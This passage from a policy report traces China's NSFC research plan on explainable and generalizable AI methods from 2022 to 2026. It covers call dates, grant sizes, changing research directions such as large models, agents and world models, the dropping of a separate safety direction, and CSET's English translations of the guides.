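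With so much overlap, a research group could have applied to both funders for similar work. The rule that applicants must explain how a new project relates to their other state grants, which NSFC already applied in 2022, helps reviewers catch duplication by one researcher. It doesn't divide the field between the two funders, and neither funder explained in its guides how they had divided it.

The ministry and NSFC later worked together on AI for science, launching a joint project in March 2023 (Xinhua, *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research*, 2023). Its subjects included mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy (Li, *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled*, 2023). The project came after the AI methods plan's first call, so it can't explain why NSFC had put science at the centre of that plan.

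The ministry was more open than NSFC about who wrote its guides, and attached a list of the drafting experts to its 2021 notice. Its ban on applying was also wider than NSFC's, covering both these experts and those who had helped write the scheme for the whole project.

### The national major project of 2026

A newer programme, the New Generation AI national major project (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项), has almost the same name as the ministry's. It published its first batch of open calls for 2026 that June, in *关于发布新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南的通知* (2026). Applications opened on 23 June and closed on 17 July.

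The new project probably continues the ministry's, but the new project's office didn't say so in the notice or mention the 2017 plan. It did explain that "national major projects" include the Innovation 2030 projects, follow-on projects and new ones looking ahead to 2035, which puts the old and new AI projects in the same class. The administration seems to have changed, because the office gave Shanghai telephone numbers for enquiries, whereas applicants in 2021 contacted the ministry's high-technology centre in Beijing.

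The project office also limits how many large grants a researcher can hold. Each researcher is generally allowed two projects in total, including pending applications. The limit covers projects they lead under the office and three types of NSFC grant in which they are senior participants. Major research plans are not among those three types, so a grant under the AI methods plan does not count towards the limit.

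## From approval to the 2026 call: the dates and what changed

NSFC approved the AI methods plan in 2021, but no available source gives the month. The first guide must have been public by 17 May 2022, because NSFC began taking applications on 16 June and the rules require it to publish a guide at least 30 days before that. The guiding expert group was presumably at work by mid-May too, since it proposes the research directions.

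The later dates are firmer:

- 16 to 23 June 2022: researchers apply to the first call.
- 1 January 2023: the first grants start.
- 31 March 2023: NSFC signs off its second guide, which goes online on 3 April. Applications run from 8 to 15 May.
- 15 to 22 April 2024: researchers apply to the third call, under NSFC's *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2024年度项目指南* (2024).
- 24 January 2025: NSFC posts the fourth guide. Applications run from 1 to 20 March.
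- 31 December 2025: the first cultivation grants end.
- 1 to 20 March 2026: researchers apply to the fifth call.
- 31 December 2026: the first key support grants end.

### The people behind the plan

No available source names the scientists who proposed the plan or the members of the guiding expert group, or records a launch meeting. The only contact in NSFC's five guides is the telephone number of the interdisciplinary department's first division. Researchers in the field very likely know the names, though, because NSFC promises a yearly conference for the plan and requires everyone who leads a grant to attend the meetings that the expert group and the management group organize.

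The research topics suggest that applied mathematicians had a large say in the guides and that some of the same people stayed involved for years, though the topics don't identify anyone. Every year from 2022 to 2025, NSFC asked for work on the "curse of memory", the difficulty some networks have in learning links between distant points in a sequence. Learning such links can require a vastly larger network and much longer training. In 2022 and 2023, NSFC also asked how encoder-decoder methods relate to the Mori–Zwanzig method, which physicists use to describe a few variables of a large system by representing the influence of all the others with a memory term and a noise term. An official drafting a national AI programme would be unlikely to think of either topic.

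### How the grants changed

The sums below are direct costs in yuan. Each total is NSFC's planned number of grants multiplied by their planned size, so actual spending may differ.

| Call | Cultivation projects | Key support projects | Integration projects | Total | Main new directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20–25 at 0.8 million | 6–8 at 3 million | none | 34–44 million | (first list) |
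| 2023 | 25–30 at 0.8 million | 6–8 at 3 million | none | 38–48 million | Diffusion models, brain-inspired networks, drug and protein design |
| 2024 | about 25 at up to 0.8 million | about 6 at 3 million | none | up to 38 million | Large models, multi-agent learning, quantum machine learning |
| 2025 | about 15 at 0.4 million | about 6 at 3 million | about 3 at 8–12 million | 48–60 million | Embodied agents, theorem proving, virtual cells |
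| 2026 | none | about 5 at 2 million | about 4 at 3–5 million | 22–30 million | World models, data-handling agents, fusion reactor design, pathology |

In each of the first three calls, NSFC planned to put about half of the money into cultivation projects. That share fell to 10–13% in 2025 and to zero in 2026, so the plan has moved away from exploratory grants. The average planned grant rose from about 1.3 million yuan in 2022 to between 2.4 and 3.3 million in 2026.

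But NSFC shrank the larger grants in 2026, cutting key support projects from 3 million yuan to 2 million and integration projects to less than half of the previous year's amount. The 2026 call also has the smallest total of the five.

NSFC didn't make this cut across all its plans. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, lists 17 such plans open that year and gives the funding terms of five, including the AI methods plan. The other four still offered cultivation projects, at about 600,000 yuan each, and key support projects, at about 2.8 million yuan over four years. One, on the science of surfaces and interfaces, also had 15 million yuan for a single integration project. The AI methods plan appears to be near its end.

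### When the plan will probably end

The guides give no end date, but the plan, which NSFC approved in 2021, probably runs from 2022 to the end of 2029. Such plans normally last eight years, and in NSFC's 2026 call for concepts, new plans start the year after approval.

The grants' end dates are better evidence. The four-year key support grants from the 2025 call end on 31 December 2029. In 2026 NSFC shortened these grants to three years, so they also end on that date. NYU Shanghai lists key support grants in the other four plans as running to the end of 2030, so the shorter term seems specific to this plan. If 2029 is the limit, a 2027 call could offer only two-year grants.

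The funding amounts are also consistent with this. NSFC does not state a total budget in any of the guides, but the five calls add up to roughly 180 to 220 million yuan. If the AI methods plan had the same 200 million yuan budget as the department's recent calls for concepts, the first four calls would have committed 158 to 190 million and left 10 to 42 million, which would explain the small call in 2026. This is only an analogy, since NSFC may have set a different figure in 2021, and the 200 million may cover more than direct costs.

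The 2022–2029 plan reached its halfway point at the end of 2025, so its mid-term evaluation was due around then. No available source shows whether the evaluation took place or what the panel concluded. NSFC may have cut the 2026 grants because of a poor evaluation, although a simpler explanation is that the budget was running out.

No list of funded projects is available either. If NSFC followed its guides, it has made between 120 and 135 awards. The first cultivation projects finished at the end of 2025, and their final reports, once public, should be the first direct evidence of what the plan produced.

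### What stayed the same and what NSFC dropped

The three core scientific questions are worded identically in NSFC's Chinese guides of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026, and CSET's English version of the 2025 guide matches. The opening paragraph on national needs and international competition is also nearly unchanged.

The 2022 "black box" paragraph, however, is missing from NSFC's *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023) and from every later guide. Most of its content survives in the scientific goal and the core questions, but the complaint about computing power does not. In 2024 NSFC asked for models with billions of parameters, and the complaint would have fit poorly with those new directions. But NSFC may have removed it simply to tidy up a repetitive introduction.

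The idea of combining rules with learning has also narrowed. In 2022 and 2023, NSFC wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic computing in general, including ways to represent knowledge and reason with it. By 2025, the closest direction covered logic and automated theorem proving, where a computer can check every step. In 2026, the rules were mostly physical laws and geometric symmetries. One direction, for example, covers generative models whose outputs must obey conservation laws exactly. Such rules are easier to write down than medical or everyday knowledge, so the original idea perhaps worked best here.

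Mentions of explainability have fallen more noticeably. NSFC used the word in three of twelve research directions in 2022, but in only one of eleven in 2026, on scientific imaging. Several of the other 2026 directions still involve studying why something works, but it would be hard to guess the plan's name from the list alone.

### Pretraining, large models and agents

Pretraining means training a model on a large body of general data before adapting it to a particular task. NSFC mentioned it once in 2022, as a way to build knowledge into a model. In the 2023 guide, which came out four months after ChatGPT, NSFC asked for theory to explain why pretraining followed by fine-tuning works. It also added pretrained language models for scientific literature and diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. None of the guide's research directions is on large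 models as such.

That came in 2024. NSFC created a cultivation direction on "basic problems of large models", covering several puzzles that researchers had found in practice:

- scaling laws, the regular way that a model's error falls as it grows
- emergence, when larger models show abilities that smaller ones lack
- in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt
- chain-of-thought reasoning, where it works through a problem in steps

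The work for established teams was more practical. One direction required a model with at least 7 billion parameters that could handle three or more types of data, with possible uses in cars and dialogue systems.

In 2025 a large language model became one of the first three integration directions. NSFC wanted a new design that separates memory from reasoning, presumably because a network that doesn't have to hold every fact in its parameters can be smaller and cheaper. The team would have to train a model of at least 7 billion parameters from scratch on at least a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It would also study why training a model only to predict the next token works so well.

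The integration direction on theory in 2026 asks for an explanation of scaling laws. A simple one has the form

L(N) = L∞ + a·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters, L(N) is the model's error, L∞ is the error that remains however large the model gets, and a and α are numbers that researchers fit to experiments. People use such curves to plan expensive training runs without really knowing why they hold. NSFC wants to know where the law comes from and when it breaks down, and how it depends on hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The team then has to turn the answer into practical advice for training large models and test it on one with at least a billion parameters. This is the first core question of 2022 almost exactly, and it shows the plan working as designed, with a topic that began in small exploratory grants ending up in one of the largest. The team must also design a new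 architecture and show that it beats the standard transformer, but this time on only 30 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the 2025 minimum.

The role of agents also grew. NSFC did not mention them in 2022, and in 2024 it wanted several agents to learn together. The 2025 guide includes embodied agents, which act in a physical environment, such as robots. By 2026 agents were also a tool for building other AI systems. One key support project would use them to collect and clean training data, with at least 97% of its automated workflows succeeding. It would also use them to generate practice data for agents that write code or use websites.

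A separate 2026 integration project is on world models, which predict how an environment will change. NSFC asked for a model with tens of billions of parameters that can generate at least 180 seconds of continuous interactive video. The model may break key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy, at most 5% of the time.

Numerical targets like these have become normal. Only three directions had them in 2022, compared with nine of eleven in 2026. Later calls did not repeat the most ambitious early target, a 10,000-fold cut in the number of samples.

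The newer ones are more specific but look very ambitious for the money. For 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $690,000), one team must build a pathology database covering 500,000 patients, train a model with at least 30 billion parameters and test the results in 100 medical institutions. Another must produce at least three prototype aerospace engines of different thrust. NSFC presumably expects these teams to already have data, partners and other funding. Since 2023 it has required key support teams to have existing links with industry and users.

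### The end of the separate safety direction

In 2023, NSFC narrowed the 2022 "safe and reliable" direction to privacy-preserving machine learning but kept work on adversarial examples and backdoors. In 2024, it broadened the direction again under the title "safety (or security) problems of AI". It also added methods for assessing and rating the fairness and reliability of models, including large ones, which was the closest the plan came to testing large models for safety.

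The guides have not had a separate direction on safety since. Other projects still include some related work, such as detecting unfamiliar data in 2025 and risk-limited planning for robots in 2026. NSFC may have decided that safety belonged in its special programme, which had started in 2024 with topics on AI governance and alignment, but NSFC does not explain the change in the guides.

### How CSET describes the plan

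CSET described the 2023 guide as an announcement of China's research priorities in explainable and generalizable AI, and highlighted the applications in medicine, biology, physics, materials science and mathematics. In 2025 it described the plan as "cutting-edge basic research on various approaches to AI", including large generative models and brain-inspired and cognitive approaches. Neither summary presented the plan as safety funding or connected it to the State Council's 2017 strategy.

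This is a fair description, but it makes the brain-inspired and cognitive work sound more prominent than it is. They were two of the 17 directions in 2025. NSFC added brain-inspired networks in 2023, which brought the plan closer to Zhang, Zhu and Su's "third generation", and dropped them in 2026.

CSET's translators also noted the link between 通用 and the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but NSFC does not set AGI as a goal in any of the five guides.

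Both translations came out after applications had closed, so they were more useful to people following Chinese policy than to applicants. Anyone who reads only these two will miss the 2024 guide, which was the first with a separate direction for large models and the last with one for safety. The English terms also vary. CSET's 2023 version calls cultivation projects "Fostered Projects" and translates "curse of memory" as "catastrophic forgetting", which is a different problem in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. NSFC settled the English term in 2024 by printing "curse of memory" beside the Chinese.
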